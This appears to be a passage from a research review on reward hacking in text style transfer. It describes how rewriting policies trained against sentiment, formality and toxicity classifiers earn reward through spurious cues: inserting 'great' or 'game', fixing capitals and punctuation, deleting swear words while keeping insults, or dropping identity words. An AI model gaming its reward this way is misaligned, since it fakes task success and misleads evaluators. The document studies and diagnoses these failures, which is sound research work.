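### How one word outvotes a sentence

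fastText applies a linear function to the average of a sentence's word vectors. This amounts to giving each word a fixed score and adding up the scores. If "slow" scores −3, "cold" −2, "great" +6 and everything else about zero, a complaint about slow service and cold soup becomes positive as soon as "great" appears anywhere in it. The model can also use word pairs, which gives it some sense of order, but only between neighbours.

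A convolutional network reaches the same result through a different mechanism, which *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studied in classifiers for movie, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each filter scores every run of two, three or four words and keeps only its highest score, a step called max-pooling. A final layer weighs these maxima against one another. Adding a word to the front of a sentence leaves all the old runs in place, so no filter's maximum can fall, but some can rise. The evidence for a complaint still counts, but adding "great" raises other maxima enough to outweigh it.

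The tally depends on few phrases. On movie reviews, Jacovi and colleagues could discard about 44% of the maxima, all weak ones, without losing accuracy. They also found that filters score each word position separately, so a combination nobody writes can score higher than any natural phrase. For one filter, the best natural phrase was "still working perfect", which scored 6.42, but the highest-scoring words for the three positions, "saves", "delight" and "invaluable", add up to 9.0. On average, the best natural phrases in the Amazon model scored 30% below the best possible ones. Filters respond to some syntax, since they suppress certain negated phrases, but a filter four words wide can't connect an opening "great" with a complaint eight words later.

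Plain sentiment words are enough to cause many errors. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "positive positive" before negative sentences, accuracy on those sentences fell from 89% to 47%. Putting "bad bad bad" before positive sentences lowered accuracy on them from 91% to 38%. A single word would presumably have less effect.

### Are transformer classifiers still moved?

Transformers such as BERT let every word influence how the network represents every other word, so they could detect that an added "great" is unconnected to the sentence that follows. The evidence on whether they do is indirect, partly because research on fooling classifiers tends to avoid this edit. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) excluded sentiment words from its search, describing "amazing" placed before a negative example as a degenerate trigger. Excluding such words makes sense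 when looking for surprising flaws, but a policy in training gains nothing by avoiding them.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tested replacing words instead of adding them. Among movie reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, changing one word flipped the label in 93.5% of cases for BERT and 73.2% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Human annotators judged that 93% of the altered reviews they checked kept their original sentiment. The method tries 50 highly effective words in every position, which resembles the search a policy carries out in training. In a separate count that ignored fluency and meaning, the most effective 0.1% of words in BERT's vocabulary could each flip up to 49.4% of the reviews. These rates overstate what an added word would achieve, because replacement can also remove a word that carried the sentiment.

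DistilBERT sometimes seems to classify text by its sentiment words without accounting for the syntax around them. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) inserted negations into about 200 short reviews, such as changing "good" to "not good". The classifier's label changed for only 28.5% of the reviews. The insertions followed fixed templates, and some may not have reversed the sentiment of the whole sentence, so the true failure rate could be lower than 71.5%.

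Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *UNMASK*. They had a language model edit movie reviews to remove typical sentiment words while preserving the sentiment, and measured how far BERT's probabilities moved. The average shift was 0.26 percentage points on one data set and 0.67 on another, and none of the 13 word groups they tested had a significant effect. BERT can evidently recognise praise without words like "excellent". But even if removing a word barely changes a classifier's output, adding that word where it doesn't belong can still change it. The result also comes from a single training run per data set.

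Larger models seem somewhat steadier. *FLUKE* (2025) reports that small edits it classes as "Sentiment" changed 19% of BERT's sentiment labels, 11% of GPT-5's and 10% of DeepSeek R1's. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the figures don't isolate the effect of a stray first word. Punctuation edits changed at most 3% of labels for any model. *FLUKE* gives no reason to think that scale alone has removed the sensitivity to sentiment wording.

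None of these experiments trained a rewriting policy against a transformer classifier. Gu and colleagues did, using DistilBERT as the reward for rewriting Yelp reviews, and they added a second reward for vocabulary typical of the target star rating. This second reward compares word frequencies in the output with those in reviews at each rating. It ignores word order, so "great" earns the reward wherever it appears. It also amplifies small differences, so a gain of 0.02 in similarity to the target relative to another rating multiplies the odds of the target rating over the other by about 7.

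Even so, Gu and colleagues' policy did not learn to simply copy the review and add a word. They measured the share of each output that also appears in the source in the same order. Copying a 12-token sentence and adding one word would give a share of 92%, but their outputs averaged 48%. They had first trained the policy on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, so it already tended to reword whole reviews before reinforcement learning. The share was 45% at that point, so training against the classifier and the vocabulary reward changed that tendency little.

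## Product names, capitals and punctuation as false signs of sentiment and formality

A classifier that overreacts to "great" has at least picked a word that expresses praise. "Game" and "phone" express neither praise nor blame, but a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews can learn to treat both as evidence, because they occur unevenly in positive and negative reviews. Liu and colleagues counted them in the training data:

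| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Share positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| game | 58 | 7,548 | 0.8% | −4.9 |
| phone | 8,947 | 2,742 | 76.5% | +1.2 |

A word's log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its positive count to its negative count. It is zero for a word equally common in both classes. The training data has 277,000 positive and 279,000 negative sentences, so no correction for class size is necessary.

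A simple classifier adds up the log-odds of all the words in a sentence. Suppose the other words make a review 95% likely to be positive, which is a log-odds of 2.9. Adding the word "game" once lowers the total to −1.9 and the probability to 13%. "Phone" has a much weaker effect, in the positive direction. It would raise a sentence from 30% to 58%, which flips the label, but would raise one at 5% only to 15%.

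Training pushes a neural classifier towards something similar to this arithmetic, though it doesn't have to follow it, because the rule "game means negative" is right for 99.2% of the word's occurrences. Testing on held-out reviews would not expose the rule either, because all ten occurrences of "game" in the test sentences are in negative ones.

### What the policy did with the nouns

Liu and colleagues trained DIRR on these reviews with a fixed reward classifier. The policy learned to replace nouns with "game" or "phone". When given 500 positive reviews to make negative, it used "game" 291 times. The word doesn't appear in the source sentences, and it appears only once in human rewrites of them. In one source sentence, the reviewer "made beef bolognese in the oven and it turned out wonderfully". The rewrite changes "oven" to "game" but keeps the praise.

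The policy also avoided the word "game" when it had to write positive reviews. The word appears ten times in the 500 negative test sentences and ten times in their human rewrites, since a positive review of a game still has to mention the game. It never appears in the policy's rewrites.

An example in the other direction fits the difference in log-odds. The policy turned "don t waste your time or money on these jeans" into "don t need your time or money on these phones". It replaced both "waste" and "jeans", whereas "game" alone was enough in the bolognese sentence. "Phone" is probably too weak to outweigh an explicit complaint on its own.

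Other systems trained on the same reviews also overused "game", though to a lesser extent. B-GST used it 55 times in its rewrites of the positive reviews, and Tag&Gen, which marks the phrases that carry the style and generates replacements for them, used it 69 times. Any method that finds sentiment words by comparing their frequencies in the two classes can wrongly identify "game" as one. Li and colleagues pointed out this imbalance in 2018. DIRR's count fell to 26 when the classifier kept learning during training.

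DIRR's naturalness discriminator, which probably helped to suppress the stray "great" on Yelp, did not prevent the noun swaps. Liu and colleagues describe the exploiting model as their usual second training stage with a fixed classifier, so the discriminator was presumably active. But a reviewer could easily have written "this game does the job i need it for", another of the policy's outputs, so the exploit is detectable only from how often the policy uses "game".

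Using "Game" this often doesn't reduce the policy's reward much. The word occurs in at most 1.4% of the training sentences and in up to 29% of the policy's outputs, counting both directions. An ideal discriminator based only on the presence of this word would give outputs containing it a probability of about 0.045 of being human. After weighting, the penalty is 1.2 points compared with a word that is equally common in both, while an edit that moves the classifier from 5% to 95% adds 5.9 points.

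### The same mistake in three classifiers

The fastText evaluation classifier scored the exploiting policy at 83.2% accuracy, human rewrites at 43.0%, and unchanged copies of the source sentences at 21.1%. Product names probably explain part of the low human score. Someone who rewrites a positive phone review as a negative one keeps the word "phone", which the classifier still treats as a sign of positive sentiment.

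Human raters also disagreed with the fastText classifier about the other systems. They scored DIRR higher than Tag&Gen for style, at 2.09 against 1.98 out of 3, although fastText scored Tag&Gen much higher, at 79.9% against 62.2%. Liu and colleagues did not ask raters to score the exploiting policy's outputs.

As on Yelp, the trick carried over from the convolutional reward classifier to fastText. To see whether a stronger model would resist it, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT as a sentiment classifier:

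| Rewrites | Accuracy by fastText | Accuracy by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| DIRR | 62.2% | 57.6% |
| Exploiting policy | 83.2% | 70.4% |

BERT ranks the three sets of rewrites in the same order, with the worst first. The fault therefore lies mainly in the training data, and combining classifiers trained on the same reviews would not remove it. The choice of classifier still matters, since the exploiting policy scores 40 points higher than the human rewrites under fastText and 19 points higher under BERT.

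Neither column isolates the effect of the nouns. Liu and colleagues don't report a test that puts the original nouns back, which would be the counterpart of deleting the first word on Yelp.

### Capitals and full stops in formality classifiers

Formality classifiers could make a similar mistake with capital letters, punctuation, contractions and sentence length. Many are trained on GYAFC. In a sample of its formal rewrites that Rao and Tetreault examined, 46% changed capitals, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded contractions. *Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL* (Briakou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) found broadly similar habits among people rewriting Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian.

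A classifier can often detect formality from capitals and punctuation alone. *Detecting Text Formality* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2023) tested a baseline that checks only whether the first word has a capital and whether the sentence has punctuation. This baseline labelled 74.2% of GYAFC test sentences correctly, compared with 64.2% for a classifier using averaged fastText word vectors, 78.0% for BERT and 87.8% for DeBERTa-large, the best model.

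The baseline accepted 98.5% of the formal sentences and 53.6% of the informal ones. Having both marks is therefore weak evidence of formality, adding log(0.985/0.536) = 0.6 to the log-odds, while lacking at least one is strong evidence against it, changing the log-odds by log(0.015/0.464) = −3.4. A rewrite that adds what is missing raises the log-odds by 4.0, nearly as much as "game" shifts them in Amazon reviews. If the classifier had no other evidence and the classes were equally common, this would raise the probability of "formal" from 3% to 65%.

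These figures show that the marks are informative, but not that trained classifiers rely on them. The most direct evidence that they do comes from the documentation of s-nlp's *roberta-base-formality-ranker*, a publicly available classifier. Its developers altered some of the training texts by changing the case, removing punctuation or adding a final full stop, because the model was otherwise "over-reliant on punctuation and capitalization".

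The alterations to the training text did not fully remove the model's reliance on capitals and punctuation. The finished model labels 90.9% of GYAFC test sentences correctly, but only 82.2% when they are lowercased and stripped of punctuation, so its error rate nearly doubles. Part of that drop may be legitimate, since capitals and punctuation also carry real information about formality. The documentation gives no figures for a model trained without the alterations.

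Dementieva and colleagues' results also contain some evidence that classifiers do not rely heavily on capitals. A version of BERT that converts all text to lower case scored 77.4%, compared with 78.0% for the version that keeps capitals. For DistilBERT, the figures were 80.0% and 80.1%. Capitals evidently add little to the information in the rest of the sentence. But a classifier that could do without capitals may still respond to them when they are present, which is enough for a policy to exploit.

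As expected, DeBERTa-large misclassified informal sentences more often (18.7%) than formal ones (6.6%). The informal sentences it called formal include "U come and go , come and go." and "Someone watches him every move now!", which both start with a capital and end with punctuation. But individual examples can't show whether the capitals and punctuation caused these errors. A multilingual version of DistilBERT also called an informal sentence formal, even though it contains "lemme know" and has no capital at the start or full stop at the end.

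### Contractions and length

There is less evidence on contractions. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) lists them among the signs of informal writing, along with short words and abbreviations. *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (Pavlick and Tetreault, 2016) trained a model to predict human formality ratings and tested groups of features separately. On sentences from Yahoo Answers, capitalization features achieved 50% of the full model's correlation with the ratings, and punctuation features achieved 47%. Contractions were in a group that achieved 56%, but that group also included word length, word frequency and a dictionary of formal words, so the contribution of contractions alone is unknown.

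Capitals and punctuation mattered less in the other kinds of text. In professional emails, the features for capitals achieved only 24% of the full model's correlation, and in news the features for punctuation achieved 20%. Most people who write news or business email capitalise properly whatever their tone. A classifier trained on forum posts, such as a GYAFC classifier, therefore probably depends more on capitals and punctuation than one trained on email.

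Sentence length separates formal from informal text only in some data. Pavlick and Tetreault found that length correlated with formality ratings at 0.53 in emails, 0.51 in blogs and 0.23 in Yahoo Answers. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), which describes a collection of translations sorted by formality, reports that the formal sentences are much longer in every target language. But classifiers did some of the sorting, so the difference may partly reflect what they already treated as formal.

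Length is a much poorer guide to formality when both sentences have the same content. In GYAFC, the average length rises only from 11.9 words in the informal originals to 12.6 in the formal rewrites. Pavlick and Tetreault also used a readability formula based on word and sentence length to pick the more formal sentence in 1,000 pairs of originals and rewrites. The formula was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 88% for their full model.

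A reward classifier trained on GYAFC is therefore unlikely to favour long sentences. One trained on unrelated formal and informal texts is more likely to, and a policy trained against it might pad its outputs. A length penalty like DIRR's partly protects against this.

### When the mark is part of the attribute

"Game" has nothing to do with sentiment, so any credit for it is a mistake. Capitals are harder to judge. One of the human rewrites that Pavlick and Tetreault collected changes only the capitals, from "i do not like walmart." to "I do not like Walmart." Most readers would call the second version more formal.

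Formality has no settled definition. Pavlick and Tetreault explain that some researchers define it by the situation, such as the social distance between writer and reader, while others define it by something close to clean text, free of slang and bad grammar. Fixing the capitals is real style transfer under the second definition but barely counts under the first. Pavlick and Tetreault open with the informal sentence "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER." Cleaned up, it would read "That is the stupidest suggestion ever." This version has the right capitals, no contraction and a full stop, but it would still be out of place in a formal letter.

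The useful comparison is between the credit a classifier gives to such edits and the credit readers give. Rao and Tetreault's results allow a rough estimate, because they built a rewriting system out of fixed rules. It corrects capitals, expands contractions, removes repeated letters and punctuation, replaces slang from a list and masks swear words with asterisks. It never rephrases anything. Human raters and a formality classifier scored its outputs for 500 sentences on a scale where −3 is very informal and 3 is very formal:

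| Text | Human raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Informal original | −1.23 | −1.00 |
| Output of the rules | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| Human rewrite | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Share of the human rewrite's gain achieved by the rules | 40% | 56% |

Readers also rated text substantially higher when the rules were applied, so a policy that learned them would not only be exploiting the classifier. The classifier's scores rose more than the readers' did, but not drastically more. The rules for slang and swear words go beyond surface marks, so less than the full 40% should be attributed to capitals, punctuation and contractions. The classifier was also an older model, and a more recent one could overrate these changes by more or less.

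*Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of formal text, which requires features such as hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs. It adds a "casual" level between informal and formal for text that is clean but relaxed. A trained classifier accepted 91.1% of GYAFC's formal sentences as formal. GPT-4o, applying the stricter definition to a sample of 1,000, accepted 9.8%.

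Both percentages should be read with caution. Yu, Koh and colleagues credit the classifier to Dementieva and colleagues, and in a separate check, a multilingual classifier from the same source called every test sentence formal, even those that human raters had found very informal. If the same model produced the 91.1%, the figure means little. The stricter definition is also demanding, since few people answering questions on a forum would meet it even when asked to be formal. But the human ratings support the same conclusion, since the average GYAFC rewrite scored 0.38, closer to neutral than to "somewhat formal".

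Many rewrites are close to neutral, where classifiers are least reliable. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, tested a classifier that had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 90 out of 100 on human-written English sentences. On the outputs of rewriting systems, it became less accurate the closer the human rating was to neutral, and most outputs were close to neutral. In more than half of the comparisons they reviewed from earlier work, binary formality classifiers failed to pick the system that human raters preferred. The paper recommends models that predict a degree of formality instead of a yes or no.

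A graded formality score would also help with surface marks such as capitals and punctuation. A binary classifier may give nearly full reward to a sentence that has just crossed the boundary into "formal". A graded model can give partial reward for a capital letter and leave more to gain from better wording, although it may still reward the capital too much.

### Have rewriting policies learned to do this?

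Nobody appears to have documented a policy that learned to earn a formality reward through capitals, punctuation, contractions or length. Liu and colleagues also trained DIRR on GYAFC, and they report no such behavior. DIRR did not outscore the human rewrites on formality, as the Amazon policy did on sentiment. The evaluation classifier accepted 71.8% of DIRR's formality rewrites and 84.5% of the human ones. However, DIRR's outputs stayed much closer to their sources, with a self-BLEU of 59.9 compared with 21.5 for the human rewrites.

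That is weak evidence that the policy was making real improvements. Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings of formality, because they thought the difference between formal and informal sentences was too hard for annotators to judge accurately. If DIRR had been correcting punctuation and little else, their human evaluation would not have shown it.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* reports that, in sentiment and formality tasks, a style classifier trained once in advance was not enough to get outputs in the target style. This is consistent with the model exploiting the classifier, but the paper doesn't describe what the failed outputs contained.

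The example from Upadhyay and colleagues quoted earlier, "that is just the way it is, i would advise", has a lowercase "i" where the source had a capital. Either the policy had not learned the simplest edit available, or preprocessing had removed capitals from the data. Converting all text to lowercase easily stops a policy from exploiting capitals, but it also stops the policy from learning to use them correctly.

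Models easily learn surface edits even without a reward. When Rao and Tetreault trained a phrase-based translation model on about 50,000 GYAFC pairs, it mainly reproduced the edits in their hand-written rules. To make it learn more than these, they had to apply the rules to the source sentences before training. Briakou, Lu and colleagues found that complex neural models did about as well as a similar set of rules in Portuguese, French and Italian. Some crowdworkers also made only minimal edits, which, along with changes to the meaning, were one of the two main reasons for poor rewrites.

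Yu, Koh and colleagues show how strong this habit can become through imitation alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on GYAFC and judged its formal rewrites by their stricter definition. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06, compared with 0.66 for the same model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on their three-level data raised the score to 0.88, but the test favoured that version because the same definition shaped both its training data and the test. The fall from 0.66 to 0.06 doesn't depend on the new data, and it suggests that fine-tuning on GYAFC taught the model to leave its formal rewrites casual.

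If a policy begins with this habit and then trains against a classifier that rewards it, training would probably not remove it. Correcting a capital or a full stop doesn't change the content, so it should barely lower the similarity score. But a policy can add a missing capital or full stop only once, whereas it can put an Amazon noun such as "game" into almost any review. In Dementieva and colleagues' test data, more than half of the informal sentences already had both the capital and the full stop. The policy can raise its score on those sentences only by changing something else. The same applies to the other sentences once every candidate in a GRPO group has both.

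## Toxicity classifiers: keeping the insult without the swear word, or dropping the message

A policy can fool a sentiment classifier by adding a word, and it may be able to fool a toxicity classifier by removing one, because toxic comments often contain swear words and a classifier can learn to rely on them. A detoxifying policy can get a low toxicity score while failing at the task, either by removing the offensive words but keeping the hostility or by replacing the whole message with something harmless.

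A detoxification model might be given the comment "Only a damn idiot would vote for this bus plan." A fair rewrite would keep the writer's opposition to the plan and drop the abuse of its supporters. The comment and the scores below are invented, but the reward is the one Yu and colleagues used for detoxification, λ × p(non-toxic) + similarity, with λ = 5 as in their final model.

| Output | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent? | Reward |
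|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.03 | 1.00 | yes | 1.15 |
| "Voting for this bus plan would be a mistake." | 0.97 | 0.76 | yes | 5.61 |
| "Only someone without a brain would vote for this bus plan." | 0.95 | 0.88 | yes | 5.63 |
| "People will vote on this bus plan." | 0.99 | 0.70 | yes | 5.65 |

A rewrite that removes the insult and keeps the message scores lower than one that only removes the swear word or a bland one that drops the message. The version that keeps the insult gains from staying close to the source, and the bland version gains from containing nothing objectionable. A fluency check doesn't help, because all three are good English.

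Changing λ doesn't help either. Below 4.5 the insult has the highest reward, and above 4.5 the bland sentence does. The honest rewrite is between them on both scores, so it can't have the highest weighted sum if it lies below the straight line connecting them. At its non-toxic score of 0.97, that line is at a similarity of 0.79, and the honest rewrite reaches only 0.76. With other scores the honest rewrite could win, but raising λ always increases the reward for dropping the message relative to the reward for keeping the insult.

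### What GRPO did to the scores

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with this reward. A BERT classifier trained on ParaDetox scored non-toxicity, and a general sentence-similarity model supplied the rest of the reward. They used different models for evaluation: a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, the SIM measure described earlier, and a classifier of grammatical acceptability. All figures are percentages on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences.

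| Rewrites | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| Llama, supervised only | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama, full method | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, supervised only | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen, full method | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

For Llama, the evaluation classifier accepted about 66 more outputs as non-toxic from the full method than from the supervised model, and the fluency classifier accepted about 32 fewer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO, because the supervised models were trained on all the human rewrites in the training set, whereas the full method started with a filtered fifth of them and then used GRPO on toxic sentences without rewrites.

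The loss of fluency may partly reflect the rough style of the human rewrites that the model first imitated, so it may not be a sign of damage. The full method's outputs are almost exactly as fluent as the human rewrites. When Yu and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama without supervised training first, fluency was higher, at 96.86% of outputs, not counting the 99 inputs that the model refused to rewrite.

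The similarity scores are some evidence that the policy didn't often drop the message. If it had often replaced complaints with bland remarks, similarity should have fallen well below the supervised model's, but it fell by less than a point. However, a policy that deleted swear words and left the hostility in place would also score high on similarity, so the averages can't distinguish that from careful editing.

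Using a second classifier for evaluation gives some protection, since a trick that works only on the reward classifier should fail on the second one, but the protection is limited here because the two were trained on related text. The evaluation classifier was trained on comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and the toxic sentences in ParaDetox also come from Jigsaw's comments. If insults without swear words are rare in both training sets, both classifiers will probably miss them.

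### What it means to beat the human rewrites

Llama's joint score of 69.61 is higher than the human rewrites' 65.36, and Yu and colleagues suggest that their method could replace human annotation in building future data sets. The way they calculate the joint score gives reason for doubt. For each sentence, it is

joint score = non-toxic (0 or 1) × similarity to the source × fluent (0 or 1)

Any output that passes both classifiers therefore gets a score equal to its similarity to the toxic original. In the bus example, the rewrite without the insult would score 0.76 and the one with it 0.88.

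Nearly all of Llama's lead comes from similarity. Out of 671 outputs, it has about three more non-toxic ones and one more fluent one than the human writers. Its average similarity is 6.5% higher than theirs in relative terms, and so is its joint score. A person who replaces an insult with a reasoned objection changes more of the sentence than someone who deletes a word, and the extra change lowers the joint score.

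Models trained only to imitate the human rewrites also scored higher than those rewrites. A BART model trained on the ParaDetox pairs scored 66.40, and the model released with the data set scored 67.83. Both probably learned to make smaller edits, since their similarity scores were 86.68 and 85.77. They are unlikely to have become better at detoxification than the people they learned from.

Llama's lead over the imitators is also less secure than its lead over the human rewrites. Yu and colleagues' appendix gives results for four values of λ:

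| λ | Non-toxic | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.85 | 84.54 | 67.23 |
| 3 | 94.34 | 83.99 | 67.52 |
| 5 | 95.98 | 82.39 | 69.61 |
| 7 | 95.23 | 82.62 | 67.26 |

Only λ = 5 scores higher than the model released with ParaDetox, which scores 67.83. All four score higher than the human rewrites, which would be expected if the joint score favours small edits.

As λ rose from 1 to 5, outputs became less toxic and less similar to their sources, as in the bus example. At 7, the share of non-toxic outputs dipped. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward classifier is more lenient than the evaluation classifier, so some toxicity no longer lowers the policy's reward. That would be a direct case of the policy reaching the limits of its reward classifier, but the dip is only five sentences and could easily be chance.

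GRPO improved scores on a classifier the model was not trained against, which is a real achievement. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports any human ratings, so the results don't show that readers would find the outputs less hostile or prefer them to the human rewrites.

### Hostility without swear words

Yu and colleagues say their method is weak at handling implicit toxicity, which is hostility without openly offensive words, such as sarcasm or insinuation. They blame the training data, which contains few examples of it, and add that even human annotators can miss it. A policy trained to raise its score could exploit the same gap by turning open insults into implicit ones.

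Nobody appears to have counted how often a policy trained by reinforcement learning removes the swear word but keeps the insult. The closest published examples come from a system trained only on sentence pairs. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model to detoxify text in 15 languages, sampled three rewrites of each sentence and kept the one with the best joint score. They read 150 rewrites in each language. One French rewrite replaces a vulgar insult with "idiots", and an Italian one still calls its readers losers and idiots.

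In Hebrew, where much of the test data was political argument, the model failed in both ways. It sometimes removed political criticism that was not toxic, and sometimes left implicit hostility intact. These failures probably come more from the model and its training data than from the score, because choosing the best of three samples optimizes against a classifier much less than thousands of training steps do. But they show that a modern language model can easily produce both kinds of bad rewrite, and GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy occasionally produces it.

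The boundary between toxicity and message is unclear. Yu and colleagues instruct their model to remove insults and attacks while keeping the "original viewpoint and emotional tone", which is hard when the viewpoint is contempt. One example rewrite in the few-shot prompt they used for a baseline turns a bitter comment on how the Catholic Church treats married gay people into "The church is full of unrighteous people", which drops the specific complaint but is still an insult.

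Some toxic sentences have no acceptable rewrite, because nothing would remain without the insult. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) found many of these while collecting data for a detoxification competition, described in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*. Their Japanese annotator went through 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600. Most of the others were toxic from beginning to end. For French, they asked a language model which sentences a writer could detoxify, and it rejected about half of the most toxic ones and 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

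Competition data leaves such sentences out, but unfiltered comments would regularly include them. A policy trained on those comments could raise its reward on such sentences only by disguising the insult or writing something else, so training would reinforce one of these failures whenever the policy produced a high-scoring output. Rewarding the policy for declining to rewrite would give it a third option, but Yu and colleagues' reward doesn't do this.

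### Fixed thresholds for meaning and fluency

*AMEND* does not use reinforcement learning. It guards against rewrites that drop the message, which it calls an "evasion trap", with the fixed thresholds described earlier. A candidate's toxicity score counts only if its similarity is at least 0.72 and its fluency is at least 0.70. If no candidate meets both thresholds, the system accepts no rewrite in that round.

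In the bus example, the bland sentence is rejected because its similarity of 0.70 is below the minimum, while the other two rewrites pass. Under *AMEND*'s weights, the version with the insult scores 0.94 and the honest rewrite 0.91, so the system would choose the one with the insult. A minimum similarity can't filter out hostility kept from the source, because keeping it makes the rewrite more similar to the source.

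*AMEND* relies on its toxicity score to catch insults that contain no swear words. The score comes from a prompted language model, which may recognise such insults more often than a small classifier would. The published results can't show whether it does, because an output counts as non-toxic if it contains no word from a fixed list, so "Only someone without a brain" would presumably pass.

The word list also gives a perfect toxicity score to a baseline that only masks offensive words. This baseline shares slightly more words with the human rewrites than *AMEND*'s selected outputs do (0.751 against 0.738). It loses only because a rule-based fluency score penalises the visible gaps. A policy that deleted the same words without leaving gaps would avoid that penalty.

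The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the thresholds. Choosing among three differently prompted rewrites gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single prompt, but having more candidates could explain the gain. Isolating the effect would require comparing results from the same candidates with and without thresholds, which the experiments do not do. They also include no human ratings.

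A training reward could easily enforce the thresholds by giving zero reward to any output below them. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every candidate gets zero, so a strict threshold could stall training on hard inputs. A threshold on a measure like SIM could also exclude good rewrites. The human rewrites in ParaDetox average 0.77 on SIM, which suggests that many of them fall below 0.72. *AMEND*'s similarity score comes from a language model and may use the scale differently, so the right threshold would have to be found separately for each measure.

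### Identity words as false signs of toxicity

A toxicity classifier can also treat inoffensive words as signs of toxicity. Words for social groups, such as "gay", occur disproportionately often in toxic comments because people attack those groups. A classifier can learn to associate these words with toxicity, just as the Amazon classifier learned to associate "game" with bad reviews.

The best-known evidence of the consequences comes from open-ended generation, where a model continues a prompt and has no source text to preserve. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs and steering the model away from toxic text during generation. They measured the result with Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier.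 The strongest combination of methods cut the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 1%.

Human raters agreed that the methods made the outputs less toxic on average. But they often disagreed with the classifier about outputs that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity, and after strong detoxification, most of those were false alarms. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

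If a method removes most of the truly toxic outputs, false alarms will make up a larger share of the outputs the classifier still flags, so a rise in that share doesn't prove that the model has exploited the classifier. But once most of the remaining high scores are false alarms, further training can lower them mainly by teaching the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

When a toxicity classifier penalises identity words, the easiest way for a rewriting model to avoid the penalty is to delete them. Suppose the input is "My gay neighbour hates this damn bus plan", and the classifier scores it at 0.90 for non-toxicity without "damn" and 0.97 without both "damn" and "gay". With λ = 5, deleting "gay" adds 0.35 to the reward. The deletion increases the total reward unless similarity falls by more than that, which is unlikely for one word in seven. The output would read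 well and contain no insult, but it would omit a fact about the neighbour that the writer chose to include.

Neither Yu and colleagues nor *AMEND* reports how often identity words disappear, so we don't know whether trained policies remove them. Counting these words in the inputs and outputs would be an easy test, like the count that revealed the problem with "game".

Welbl and colleagues also found that, after they filtered the training data, prompts in African-American English still led 22% of the time to at least one continuation that Perspective classified as toxic, compared with 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters saw no such difference. They gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, and the standard errors (0.03 and 0.04) were larger than the gap. A rewriting policy trained against such a classifier could earn reward by turning dialect into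 standard English, whether or not the original was rude.

The filtered models' prediction also worsened more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for text about ethnic minorities than European Americans. This came from filtering the training data rather than from a reward, but it shows how a classifier's errors can make a model less able to write about the people concerned.

### Do people agree with the automatic scores?

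Detoxification competitions let researchers compare automatic scores with human judgment across many systems. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams submitted rewrites in nine languages. The organizers first ranked the teams by an automatic score, which multiplied a toxicity classifier's output by similarity to the source and by overlap with a human rewrite. Crowdworkers then rated rewrites of 100 sentences per language.

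For English, the human and automatic rankings of the 17 rated systems are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.07. The system that people rated highest, at 0.907, ranked 15th on the automatic score. The organisers warned that teams could see the automatic leaderboard and may have tuned their systems to it. The toxicity classifier is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the automatic score also measures overlap with a single human rewrite, which penalises good rewrites that use different words. Several of the systems that people preferred were prompted language models that had never learned the annotators' style.

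One team in the competition, MarSanAI, trained the language model Mistral 7B with PPO, using the organisers' own toxicity classifier as the reward. Its English rewrites scored 0.504 on the automatic metric, compared with 0.711 for human rewrites, but crowdworkers rated the two about equally, at 0.889 and 0.885. This result counts against the idea that training a model directly against a toxicity classifier usually ends in obvious failure.

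The rating procedure could have missed rewrites that kept an insult but removed the swear word. Crowdworkers judged toxicity by choosing which was more offensive, the original or the rewrite. A rewrite got full marks if they chose the original, so removing the swear word could be enough. A sample item from the meaning task shows a rewrite of this kind, in which a vulgar insult to someone called Greenman becomes "an unpleasant person". Rewrites that dropped the message were more likely to lose points, because crowdworkers also judged whether the two sentences meant the same thing.

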